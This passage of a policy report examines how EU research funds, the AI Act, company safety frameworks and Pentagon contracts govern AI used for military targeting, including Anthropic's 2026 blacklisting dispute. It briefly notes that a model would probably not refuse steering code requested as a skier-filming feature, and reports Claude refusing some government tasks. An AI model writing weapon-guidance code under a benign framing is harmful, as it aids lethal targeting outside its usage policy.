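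Associations of universities have tried to limit the change. ERA Portal Austria's *The Guild urges safeguards as FP10 opens to dual-use research* (2026) reports that The Guild, which represents research-intensive universities, wants dual-use research to remain an exception within a civilian programme and defence research to stay outside it. The Guild also wants dual-use calls to concentrate on more mature technology, and asks for minimal restrictions on work at readiness levels 1 to 3, the earliest stages. This would protect academic freedom, but new detection methods usually begin at those levels, and researchers may publish them long before they are mature enough for a dual-use call.

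CESAER, an association of universities of science and technology, thinks the label "dual-use" causes much of the trouble. It argues in *Clarifying and optimising civil, dual-use and defence research and innovation* (2026) that nearly all advanced technology in strategic fields has potential for both civil and defence use. It would therefore keep "dual-use" only as a legal category for export control and rate projects separately on a scale of "defence-proximity", based on the nature of the research, its context and its partners. Horizon Europe would fund projects at the low end of the scale and leave them open to international collaboration. The Defence Fund's successor would fund projects closer to military use, with tighter restrictions.

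A scale of this kind could help evaluators respond to the gradual drift towards military use that Rees describes, because they could move a project up a step without declaring it a weapon. But CESAER's scale is mainly for deciding how much secrecy and security a project needs. A tracker with civilian partners would get a low rating, and so the fewest restrictions, even if it were well suited to steering a munition.

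Opening Horizon Europe to dual use would help ethical review in one way, because researchers could describe a military application without losing their eligibility, and evaluators could then assess it. Evaluators would need instructions for doing so, however, and a programme that welcomes military uses might simply record the information as a benefit.

The Council, which represents the member states, agreed a partial negotiating position on 26 June 2026, according to Κωστάκη's Cyprus News Agency report *Το Συμβούλιο της ΕΕ συμφώνησε στη θέση του για το νέο πρόγραμμα* (2026). The Parliament's research committee adopted its own position on 10 November, asking for €200 billion, as The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026) reported. The two institutions must still agree on a final text, so the dual-use rules may change again. Seven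 university organisations support the higher budget and want the first calls to open in January 2028, according to EUA's *Investing In What Makes Europe Strong* (2026).

### How the Defence Fund screens projects

The Defence Fund cannot ask whether a project is military, because every project is. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021) instead sets out an ethics procedure, which takes place before the Commission signs a funding agreement:

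1. The consortium, usually at least three organisations from three countries, assesses the ethical problems of its own proposal.
2. The Commission screens the proposal on the basis of this self-assessment, with help from independent experts. The experts need varied backgrounds, including recognised expertise in defence ethics.
3. Where appropriate, a proposal that raises serious ethical issues receives a fuller ethics assessment.
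4. The Commission rejects a proposal that it considers ethically unacceptable. If it accepts one with sensitive activities, it writes the conditions for them into the funding agreement.
5. Before starting the relevant work, the participants obtain any approvals they need from national or local bodies, such as a university ethics committee.

The self-assessment includes questions about AI. Anna Turek, a data protection lawyer at the European Parliament, describes them in *The European Defence Fund* (2024), a paper for Article 36, a non-profit that works to reduce harm from weapons. She writes that applicants must state which functions of a weapon will be automated or autonomous and whether AI could make the weapon indiscriminate. For a decision-support system, they must explain how people will keep meaningful control over the most important aspects of a decision. They must also consider risks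 after deployment, which American ethics boards largely have to disregard.

These questions are much more relevant to targeting than any that civil applicants must answer at a machine-learning conference. However, the requirement that applicants for decision-support systems explain how they will make the role of AI clear "to the affected individuals" fits targeting badly. It makes sense for someone whom a computer has refused a loan, but a person targeted by a drone is unlikely to receive an explanation.

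Separately, evaluators score proposals on six criteria, including technical excellence, benefit to European industry and cross-border cooperation. None concerns harm to civilians, so a proposed seeker gains no points for reducing that harm unless evaluators count the reduction as a technical advantage. The ethics procedure has to address any other questions about civilian harm.

### The exclusion of some autonomous weapons

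The Defence Fund may not support weapons that international law prohibits. It also may not pay to develop lethal autonomous weapons that leave no possibility of "meaningful human control" over which targets they choose and attack. The second exclusion applies only to strikes against humans. The Fund can still support early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes.

The Parliament added this exclusion to the Commission's proposal, which had mentioned autonomous weapons only in its preamble. According to Turek's comparison of the drafts, the Parliament first wanted to exclude weapons without meaningful human control over "selecting and attacking individual targets". The final version excludes only weapons without the *possibility* of such control, and only when they strike people. It also added the two exceptions.

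The regulation does not define "meaningful human control", which leaves the Commission and its experts considerable freedom to interpret it. A drone might have one mode in which an operator approves every strike and another in which the software chooses what to strike. A lenient reader could call this drone eligible because human control is possible in the first mode, while a stricter reader would require control to be possible in every mode that can kill someone.

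The reference to humans is just as unclear. A munition such as the Harpy searches for and attacks radars, but its explosion may kill the crew. The Fund could support a new munition of this kind without human control over each strike if the rule covers only strikes intended to hit people, but not if it also covers strikes on equipment with people in or beside it. Developers of an automated gun that guards a base could also qualify for funding under the exception for countermeasures by describing the gun as defensive.

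Turek still sees the exclusion as an important precedent. All 27 member states voted for the regulation, including some that had opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in international talks. Turek calls it the first binding international act to address autonomy in weapons explicitly, and recommends that officials explain to other governments how they apply the test. But the exclusion covers only the Fund's own money, so a member state can develop the same weapon from its national budget, subject to its legal duty to review new weapons. The amendment that opened the EIC to defence does not repeat the exclusion, so an equivalent would have to come from elsewhere, such as the conditions of the EIC's calls.

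### Perception and guidance work the Fund can support

Most work on perception, targeting and guidance remains eligible. The Fund's annual programmes cover surveillance and reconnaissance and "engagement and effectors", a category that includes weapons. Participants can carry out feasibility studies, design components, and build, test and certify prototypes. The Fund may pay all the costs of a research project, but it normally pays only 20% of the cost of a prototype, before bonuses, so that governments and companies share the expense. It cannot pay for the production or use of weapons.

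A consortium could therefore develop a detector for infantry in woodland, a tracker for moving tanks, a program that recommends targets to a commander, or an anti-tank missile that follows a vehicle after a soldier has selected it. Software for finding people is harder to classify if another project later combines it with a weapon that selects its own targets. The exclusion refers to the development of weapons, without specifying whether that can include developing a component on its own.

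Brunet (2024) counts 60 successful proposals out of 142 in the Fund's first annual call, which together received €1.17 billion. The report, *The European Defence Fund*, was written for Centre Delàs, a Spanish peace research and campaign group that opposes the Fund. The projects include EICACS (€74.8 million), on air combat by crewed aircraft and drones working together, and EuroHAPS (€43 million), on high-altitude surveillance. Brunet reports that a significant number of projects explicitly mention AI and expects most of the others to use it in some component. The public descriptions do not make clear what these systems could do by themselves.

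### ENAAT's request for the ethics documents

The European Network Against Arms Trade (ENAAT), a campaign group, tried to find out how the screening works. On 28 May 2024 it asked the Commission for all documents on the legal and ethical review of the 101 projects from the Fund's first two annual rounds. The correspondence is public in ENAAT's *Ethics screening and assessments under the European Defence Fund*.

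The Commission identified four relevant documents, including a guide for applicants that was already public. The Commission refused to release the other three: two notes on international humanitarian law, from 2021 and 2023, and a description of the Fund's methodology. According to Brunet, it relied on a rule that protects opinions for internal use if their release would seriously undermine an institution's decisions. The rule makes an exception where there is an overriding public interest.

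ENAAT appealed the next day. It argued that an overriding public interest justified releasing the documents because the Fund develops technology that could radically change how wars are fought. It also cited earlier concerns raised by members of the Parliament and by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. On 1 August 2024 the Commission's Secretariat-General reversed the refusal and ordered the release of all three documents.

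Brunet found them disappointing. He says they are mostly lists of treaties and other references and lack the minimum requirements for a proper ethical assessment. He calls the applicants' self-assessments "a box-ticking exercise" and wants independent experts from outside the military to examine every AI system the Fund supports.

His report draws mainly on research for ENAAT, so it doesn't independently confirm ENAAT's complaint. He also objects to the Fund as a whole, and would probably still object if the forms were better. But his criticism of the procedure has a basis in the regulation, under which screening starts from what the consortium writes. If its engineers describe a tracker as an aid to pilots and omit a mode that selects targets, the experts may not learn that the mode exists.

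The released documents explain the procedure but contain no assessment of a particular project. Outsiders cannot see which proposals raised serious issues, what conditions the Commission imposed, or how it applied the exclusion of autonomous weapons. They have much less information than they do about KU Leuven's committee, whose numbers of conditions and refusals are public. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a full assessment of a missile seeker would help an enemy defeat it, but the total numbers of conditions and rejections would reveal little of military value.

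### Conflicts of interest among the experts

The experts who screen and evaluate proposals are also difficult to scrutinise. The Commission publishes lists of its experts for most EU programmes, but the Defence Fund is exempt. In November 2023 the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into how the Commission avoids conflicts of interest among these experts. The findings are in the Ombudsman's December 2024 *Decision on how the European Commission ensures that there are no conflicts*.

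The Commission explained that it checks experts for conflicts of interest several times. Candidates declare any conflict in a survey, and staff compare their CVs with the organisations in each proposal, sometimes using LinkedIn or contacts in defence ministries. The chosen experts sign a code of conduct, then another declaration after seeing the proposals. Of about 300 candidates, 52 reported an actual or potential conflict in the survey. In the 2021 round, the Commission then removed two evaluators from a topic and reassigned two ethics reviewers.

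The Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, concluded that this process relied too much on what the experts reported about themselves. The Commission did not systematically ask about shares in defence companies or about relatives with an interest in a proposal, though it asks for detailed declarations from experts in some other areas. Her staff inspected nine internal notes on possible conflicts and found a systematic assessment in only two. In all nine cases, however, the Commission had removed the expert from at least the proposal in question. O'Reilly did not find that a conflict had affected a decision. She closed the case and suggested a full declaration of interests and a standard form for assessing conflicts.

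The European Ombudsman's *Commission improves conflict of interest measures for experts evaluating European Defence Fund* (2025) announced in July that the Commission had agreed to several changes. Candidates will list relatives with links to the defence industry and their own direct investments in defence companies. The Commission will keep structured records of its assessments and improve its software to search for conflicts that experts have not reported. These measures should make the experts more independent, but they will still depend on the applicants for information about the weapons.

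### How each fund treats the test project

The university group could have received its civil grant from Horizon Europe. It aimed to build a working tracker for civil use, so it could truthfully have signed the declaration. An army might also want to follow people from the air, but that would not have given evaluators a reason to exclude the project. The group would also have had to publish its papers openly. Horizon's principle for research data, "as open as possible, as closed as necessary", would have let the group withhold its drone footage, but only if someone recognised a reason to do so.

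Two years later, the company could ask the Defence Fund for money to adapt the network, probably with partners from two other countries. Its application would go through ethics screening. The outcome would depend mainly on who chooses the target:

| Version of the project | Fund | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Tracker with a civil aim | Horizon Europe | Eligible |
| The same tracker, with a military use in the proposal | Horizon Europe, until the end of 2027 | Not eligible |
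| Tracking product with civilian and defence customers | EIC, since June 2026 | Eligible |
| Strike drone whose pilot marks each target | Defence Fund | Eligible, perhaps with conditions |
| Strike drone that selects people, with no possibility of human control | Defence Fund | Excluded |
| Strike drone that selects vehicles, with no possibility of human control | Defence Fund | Unclear, because the vehicles may have people in them |

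The Defence Fund's experts would have to ask how a drone that selects its own targets goes from tracking targets to selecting them, a step no one at the university had reason to examine. They could refuse the money or require the company to keep a pilot in control, but they could not withdraw the network. The company could still continue with private investment or a contract from its own government.

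## AI laws and company safety frameworks

The European Defence Fund's conditions bind only companies that take its money. AI laws could apply much more widely, but the EU and the Council of Europe both excluded military systems from theirs. The largest AI companies test their models for a few dangerous capabilities, but not for choosing targets. Their contracts with armed forces do deal with weapons, and in 2026 a disagreement over two contract terms led the Pentagon to blacklist Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

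### The military exclusion in the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets stricter rules for riskier uses. It bans a few uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. For "high-risk" systems in fields such as policing and recruitment, it requires documentation, accuracy testing and human oversight.

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Under the text reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide (*Article 2*), the exclusion applies to any type of entity, so it covers a private drone manufacturer as well as the army that buys from it.

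The legislators gave their reasons in recital 24, an introductory paragraph that explains the law without creating duties. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* shows that they relied on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to the member states. They also noted that defence policy is subject to public international law, which they considered "the more appropriate legal framework".

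The argument from national competence is legally strong. The EU excluded some autonomous weapons from its Defence Fund, but a condition on a grant is very different from a rule for every member state's army. The argument from international law is less complete. The law of war governs whom forces may attack, and states must review new weapons. But it doesn't require software suppliers to document their training data or measure their errors, which the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Defence ministries can demand this from their suppliers, so the size of the gap depends on each country's rules.

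Recital 24 also explains what happens when a system moves between civil and military use. The table applies it to a tracking program.

| Situation | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A company sells the program only to armed forces | No |
| A company sells it to both armed forces and police | Yes, but the armed forces' own use remains outside |
| An army adopts a civil program, with or without changes | Not to the army's use |
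| A police force or relief agency adopts a military program | Yes, and the new user has to make sure it complies |

The exclusion therefore does not cover all dual-use technology. Modulos, a compliance vendor, makes the same point in its guide *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*. But being covered by the Act does not by itself create heavy duties. A program that counts lorries on a motorway is unlikely to be high-risk, even if the same company sells it to an army.

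Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* notes that national security, which the Act excludes, can be hard to separate from public security, which it covers. If police use a drone to follow a suspected terrorist, for example, that could plausibly be either.

The EU AI Act probably does not require even developers of high-risk civil systems to plan for military use. It requires them to consider foreseeable misuse, but lawful military use is not misuse in the ordinary sense, and the Act excludes it anyway. Researchers have even fewer obligations, because Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market.

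The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI in 2024 that excludes "matters relating to national defence". The organisation's founding statute of 1949 contains the same limit, which left the drafters little choice. States also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, such as domestic intelligence work, but those activities must still respect international law, including human rights obligations. The convention does not attach this condition to its exclusion of national defence.

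### Harms with thresholds

The AI Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. For the most capable models, a 2025 EU code of practice lists four risks that developers must always consider: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The list closely resembles those AI companies had already chosen for their own frontier safety frameworks.

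Each framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the company adds safeguards if a new model reaches one. The safeguards may include better protection of the model's weights (the numbers it has learned in training) and filters that block dangerous requests. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons.

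The three best-known frameworks covered the following harms in their 2025 versions. The companies revise them often, so later versions may differ.

| Framework | Harms with a threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) | CBRN weapons; AI that automates or greatly accelerates AI research |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
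| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; acceleration of AI research; early work on models that might undermine human control |

None of the three had a threshold for finding people from the air, choosing what to strike or steering a munition, and none listed use by a state's armed forces as a reason for extra tests. A model could therefore become much better at recommending targets without coming any closer to a threshold.

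The companies' definitions of severity partly explain this. OpenAI limits its framework to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. One wrongly chosen target would fall far short of that threshold. Thousands over a long war might reach it, but the framework is designed for new capabilities that make a disaster possible, not for those that make a familiar kind of harm faster or cheaper.

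The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers more subjects but has a similar limit on its scope. It reviews general-purpose AI and concentrates on emerging risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Its chapters on malicious use cover fraud and other crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Other chapters cover unreliable systems, loss of control, jobs and human autonomy. No chapter is devoted to military targeting. The chapter on reliability is relevant to a commander who asks a language model for advice, but the report does not cover small neural networks that track vehicles.

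### Usage policies and contracts

A safety framework applies to a model's capabilities, whoever the customer is. A usage policy sets out what customers may do with the model, and a contract can change that policy for a particular customer. Usage policies and contracts mention armed forces much more often than safety frameworks do.

Anthropic's arrangements with the Pentagon are unusually well documented because the two went to court. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the commercial version of Claude has three safeguards. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs software that detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and requires users to accept its policy.

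Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, has weaker monitoring. It records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the software cannot intervene. The usage policy for the Pentagon was also looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

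The court described this policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with Claude, so the company would probably have to learn of any prohibited use from someone else.

The ban on lethal autonomous warfare also does not cover most targeting work. Claude could still rank targets for an officer who approved each strike. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* describes Claude as summarising information for the Pentagon without being able to "pull a trigger". That is accurate, but a summary can influence the person who decides whether to fire. McNamee, citing *The Washington Post*, reports that during the war with Iran the military used Claude within the Maven system, which suggests and prioritises targets.

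### "Mind the Gap"

In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue that the focus on CBRN weapons has kept ISTAR out of the debate on AI safety. The paper covers foundation models, meaning large general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and Whittaker leads the foundation behind the messaging app Signal.

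A 2023 order by President Biden, which grew out of the CBRN debate, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. Khlaaf and colleagues object that computation is a poor measure of what a model can do. When they wrote, almost no model had passed the main threshold, and other developers had reproduced the abilities of large models with far less computation. A military model built for a single task could be more effective than a general one while staying far below the threshold.

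Khlaaf and colleagues are equally doubtful about keeping model weights secret. Even without the weights, an attacker can train a copy of a model on its answers to many questions, and can sometimes extract parts of its training data. Companies also already adapt commercial models for armed forces by training them further on military data, so secrecy does not prevent the uses that concern the researchers most.

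Their second argument is about personal data. Companies train foundation models on text and images that include details of people's lives, either copied from the web or bought from data brokers. These details are also useful as intelligence because they can help identify people and connect them to places and to each other. Through a foundation model, data that civilians gave up for ordinary reasons could therefore contribute to a list of targets. Khlaaf and colleagues want regulators to treat personal data as a proliferation risk, much as they treat information about making weapons. They consider removing it from training sets, and perhaps keeping military AI entirely separate from commercial models.

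The separation would also serve military security, because an enemy can study a public model and look for attacks that also work on military systems built on it. People who want more military AI could accept this argument too.

Khlaaf and colleagues cite three Israeli systems used in Gaza (Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy) as evidence that ISTAR deserves attention, but acknowledge that none of them is a foundation model. Their examples of foundation models in targeting are mostly proposals and advertisements, such as a suggestion that images generated by DALL-E could help the Pentagon's computers recognise battlefield conditions, and a contractor's offer of software to write targeting reports from public sources. The evidence was stronger by 2026, because Claude was reportedly part of Maven.

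The link between training data and target lists is less certain. A state that wants to find someone can buy location records, intercept calls or search social media, and the results will usually be more recent and reliable than what a language model retains from training. The model may be more useful for combining such records than for supplying them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warns in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the US government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of a person's whole life. Removing personal data from the training set would not prevent this, because the user supplies the records after training.

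The frameworks include CBRN weapons and omit targeting, but it is also hard to show that concern about CBRN weapons caused the neglect of ISTAR. Companies might have omitted targeting anyway, because they regard national defence as legitimate or because they want defence contracts. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

### Three replies

Defenders can reply that the frameworks exist to stop catastrophic misuse by outsiders. The thresholds support this reading, since Anthropic and OpenAI both describe the person they worry about as someone with only basic technical training who could not make a biological weapon without help. An air force, by contrast, already has weapons and people responsible for using them lawfully.

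This division of labour is reasonable as long as somebody else examines what the air force does, but it does not cover every case in *Mind the Gap*. A militia that used a commercial model to identify and locate its opponents would be an outsider misusing AI, yet this misuse would not trigger any of the thresholds. Usage policies would forbid it, but the companies would not have tested in advance how much their models could help.

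Another reply is that most targeting and guidance software is not a frontier model. This is almost certainly right for guidance, because a munition has limited power and needs small, fast software. If OpenAI added a threshold for vehicle tracking, it would reveal nothing about the trackers that arms companies train themselves. The reply is weaker for target selection, where software has to read reports, compare sources and explain a recommendation, all of which language models do well.

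The most political of the three objections is that companies should not decide a state's defence policy. An elected government answers to voters and courts for how it fights, while Anthropic answers mainly to its owners. Amodei concedes that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Yet a supplier that declines to sell for one purpose does not stop the state from buying elsewhere. A refusal comes closer to a veto when there are fewer other suppliers and the refused product is much better than theirs. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over almost exactly this question.

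### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

US defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to facts the US District Court for the Northern District of California treated as undisputed, the disagreement began that autumn over a new platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

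On 9 January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Relations between the Pentagon and Anthropic worsened after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quotes a senior official as saying that an Anthropic executive had asked the software company Palantir whether Claude had been used in the raid. The Pentagon later cited such questioning as a sign of hostility, but the court found nothing in the record showing what the executive's concern was. Amodei had told the Pentagon that his company did not object to the use.

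Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of the model. If it refused, he threatened to label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for obtaining essential goods, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out in his reply that these threats were contradictory, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that its product was indispensable.

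In his statement of 26 February, Amodei accepted military uses of AI, listing intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's existing uses and calling partially autonomous weapons vital to defending democracy. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough". He had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving the systems and accepted that fully autonomous weapons might eventually prove critical to national defence. An engineer could make much the same argument in a safety review, where a manufacturer is expected to say what its product cannot do. Amodei objected to mass surveillance because he thought it would be incompatible with democratic values even if the model worked perfectly.

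The Pentagon saw the two limits as an attempt to control its operations. Its best evidence was a claim by Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations. He said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. A commander under attack could not sensibly wait for a company to answer the phone. But the Pentagon could have solved this problem by using another supplier for the prohibited tasks, and Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many to choose from.

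On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for the Pentagon. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received formal notice of the supply chain designation the same day.

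### Two courts and two results

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. The district court in California ruled mostly in Anthropic's favour on 27 August 2026. It held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair procedure and exceeded its powers. The relevant law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary may sabotage" or subvert a national security system, and the court found no such danger. It stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose its suppliers. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal.

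The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under a 2018 supply chain law, ruling two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk in the continued use of Claude. In the majority's view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported more AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*).

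The courts also emphasised different facts about Anthropic's control over Claude. The district court found that the company could not see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The appeals court noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, which had more than once refused tasks that government users requested. Both can be true, because the tendencies a model acquires in training remain after delivery, even though the company cannot control it remotely. Claude could therefore refuse a task during an operation, but the refusal would come from the model as delivered, so the Pentagon can test for it beforehand.

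The judges reviewed the government's powers and motives and did not independently examine the technical argument that began the dispute. Neither ruling settles whether Claude is reliable enough to select targets, or whether a supplier should be able to forbid that use.

The appeals court's ruling leaves in force a label that bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case. It argued that the decision would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation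 Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing that month.

### OpenAI's and Google's terms

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified systems on 28 February, the day after the ban on Anthropic. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI also argues that its protections are better than Anthropic's. It runs the models on its own safety software in the cloud, can update that software, and has security-cleared staff involved.

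The contract is less strict than this summary. It permits all lawful purposes, and says that the AI will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause therefore prohibits only what other rules already prohibit, and US policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons outright. OpenAI says that today's rules will still apply under the contract even if the government later relaxes them. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, conclude from the published wording and American contract law that they apparently will not. The wording gives this conclusion some support, because it includes a date for the Pentagon directive on testing but not for the rules on human control.

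OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device, which a cloud-only contract does not allow. This is convincing for the last seconds of a drone's flight, when a delay or a lost connection could make the drone miss. But a model in a data centre can select targets minutes or hours earlier, and another program can send the result to the weapon. The cloud requirement therefore restricts guidance much more than target selection.

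In April, Google signed a deal letting the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". According to The Next Web, more than 580 employees had asked the company's chief executive to refuse such an arrangement. Under the reported contract, the system should not be used for "autonomous weapons (including target selection) without appropriate human oversight and control". Of the three companies' published or reported terms, only Google's mention target selection. But eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reports that Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, dismissed the restrictions as "aspirational language".

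| Company | Rule on autonomous weapons | How the company can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | No lethal autonomous warfare | By contract only |
| OpenAI | Not where law or policy requires human control | Own safety software, cloud access, staff, right to terminate |
| Google | Not without "appropriate" human oversight | No veto over lawful operations |

Anthropic had the clearest rule but little power to enforce it. OpenAI has more power to enforce its rule, though the Pentagon can partly rewrite it. Under all three, an officer could use a language model to help choose targets and then approve the strike.

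On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The eight include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, but not Anthropic. In July, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information" about the safeguards in these contracts. Most of what outsiders know about the contracts comes from companies defending their terms, from leaks and from Anthropic's lawsuits.

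### How these rules treat the test project

The AI Act would have little effect on the university group. The group's work before release counts as research, and an openly published program for tracking people and vehicles would probably not be high-risk unless someone offered it for a purpose such as policing. The Act does not cover the company's strike drone if armed forces are its only customers. If the company also sold its tracking software to police, it would have to check whether the Act's duties applied, but only for the police version.

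The frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would not apply to the network, even if they had a threshold for targeting, because none of these companies built it. The university group is not required to write its own framework.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's ordinary usage policies restrict weapons work, so they could matter if the drone's makers used one of these companies' language models to write the steering code. However, an engineer could ask for a program that keeps a moving object in the centre of a camera's view. A drone that films skiers needs the same function, so the model would probably not refuse.

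A contract with the Pentagon would matter only if a language model helped choose the target. If the model read surveillance reports and recommended a vehicle, which a pilot then marked for the drone, none of the three companies' terms would clearly prohibit this. If the model sent its choice straight to the drone, Anthropic's old terms would have forbidden it. Whether OpenAI's terms allowed it would depend on current Pentagon policy, and whether Google's did would depend on what counts as appropriate oversight. If the university's small network chose the vehicle by itself, the drone would be just as autonomous, but none of these terms would apply.

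## Weapons reviews and defence engineering standards

When the test project's company offers its drone to an army, the drone faces checks that universities and AI companies don't carry out. Lawyers review it as a weapon, engineers work through its hazards, and in the United States three senior officials may have to approve it. These checks are the strongest argument for treating perception research as ordinary engineering. The armed forces can judge a tracker by its warhead, target and battlefield, which a conference reviewer can't do from a paper, and they can test the weapon and refuse it. The strength of the argument depends on the checks, which differ in what they cover and when they begin.

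### The legal duty to review weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, obliges governments to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. They must do so during its "study, development, acquisition or adoption", before it enters service. A government that buys a weapon abroad must make its own determination, even if the seller's government has already approved the weapon.

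About 175 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and Ukraine. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, India, Turkey, Iran and Pakistan are not parties either. American forces have nevertheless reviewed their weapons since 1974 under the Pentagon's own policy. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) write that the duty is arguably part of customary law, which would bind every state, but they acknowledge that scholars debate this.

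Perhaps only twenty states have publicly described a standing procedure for reviewing weapons, among them Australia, Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Britain and the United States. Article 36 doesn't require governments to publish their reviews, so other states may be conducting reviews without disclosing them, or may not be conducting any.

The lawyers first check whether a treaty bans the weapon, as treaties do for chemical weapons and blinding lasers. If not, they consider whether it causes unnecessary suffering, whether forces can direct it at a specific military target and limit its effects, and whether it would do severe and lasting damage to the environment. For a small drone with an ordinary explosive charge, most of these questions are easy, but whether forces can direct it at a specific target is difficult to answer because it depends on the software. The lawyers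 need engineers to tell them how often the tracker follows the right object, and in what conditions.

Reviewers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use, so a rifle passes even though a soldier could use it to murder someone. A favourable review does not make any particular attack lawful, since the commander must still verify the target and weigh the expected harm to civilians each time.

### Hazards and risk acceptance under MIL-STD-882

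Safety engineers look for ways in which a weapon could hurt the wrong people. The Pentagon's standard for this work is MIL-STD-882, now in version E. It sets out a cycle that continues for as long as the weapon is in service:

1. Engineers list the hazards and the accidents that each could cause.
2. They rate the severity of each accident, from catastrophic (which includes any death) to negligible, and its probability, from frequent to improbable.
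3. A matrix combines the two ratings into a high, serious, medium or low risk.
4. The engineers reduce the risk. They should change the design if they can, and rely on warnings or training only if they can't.
5. They test the change and rate the risk again.
6. An official accepts what remains. A program manager can accept medium and low risks, but a serious risk goes to a more senior executive and a high one to the head of acquisition for that branch of the armed forces.

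An entry for the test project's drone might look like this, with invented figures:

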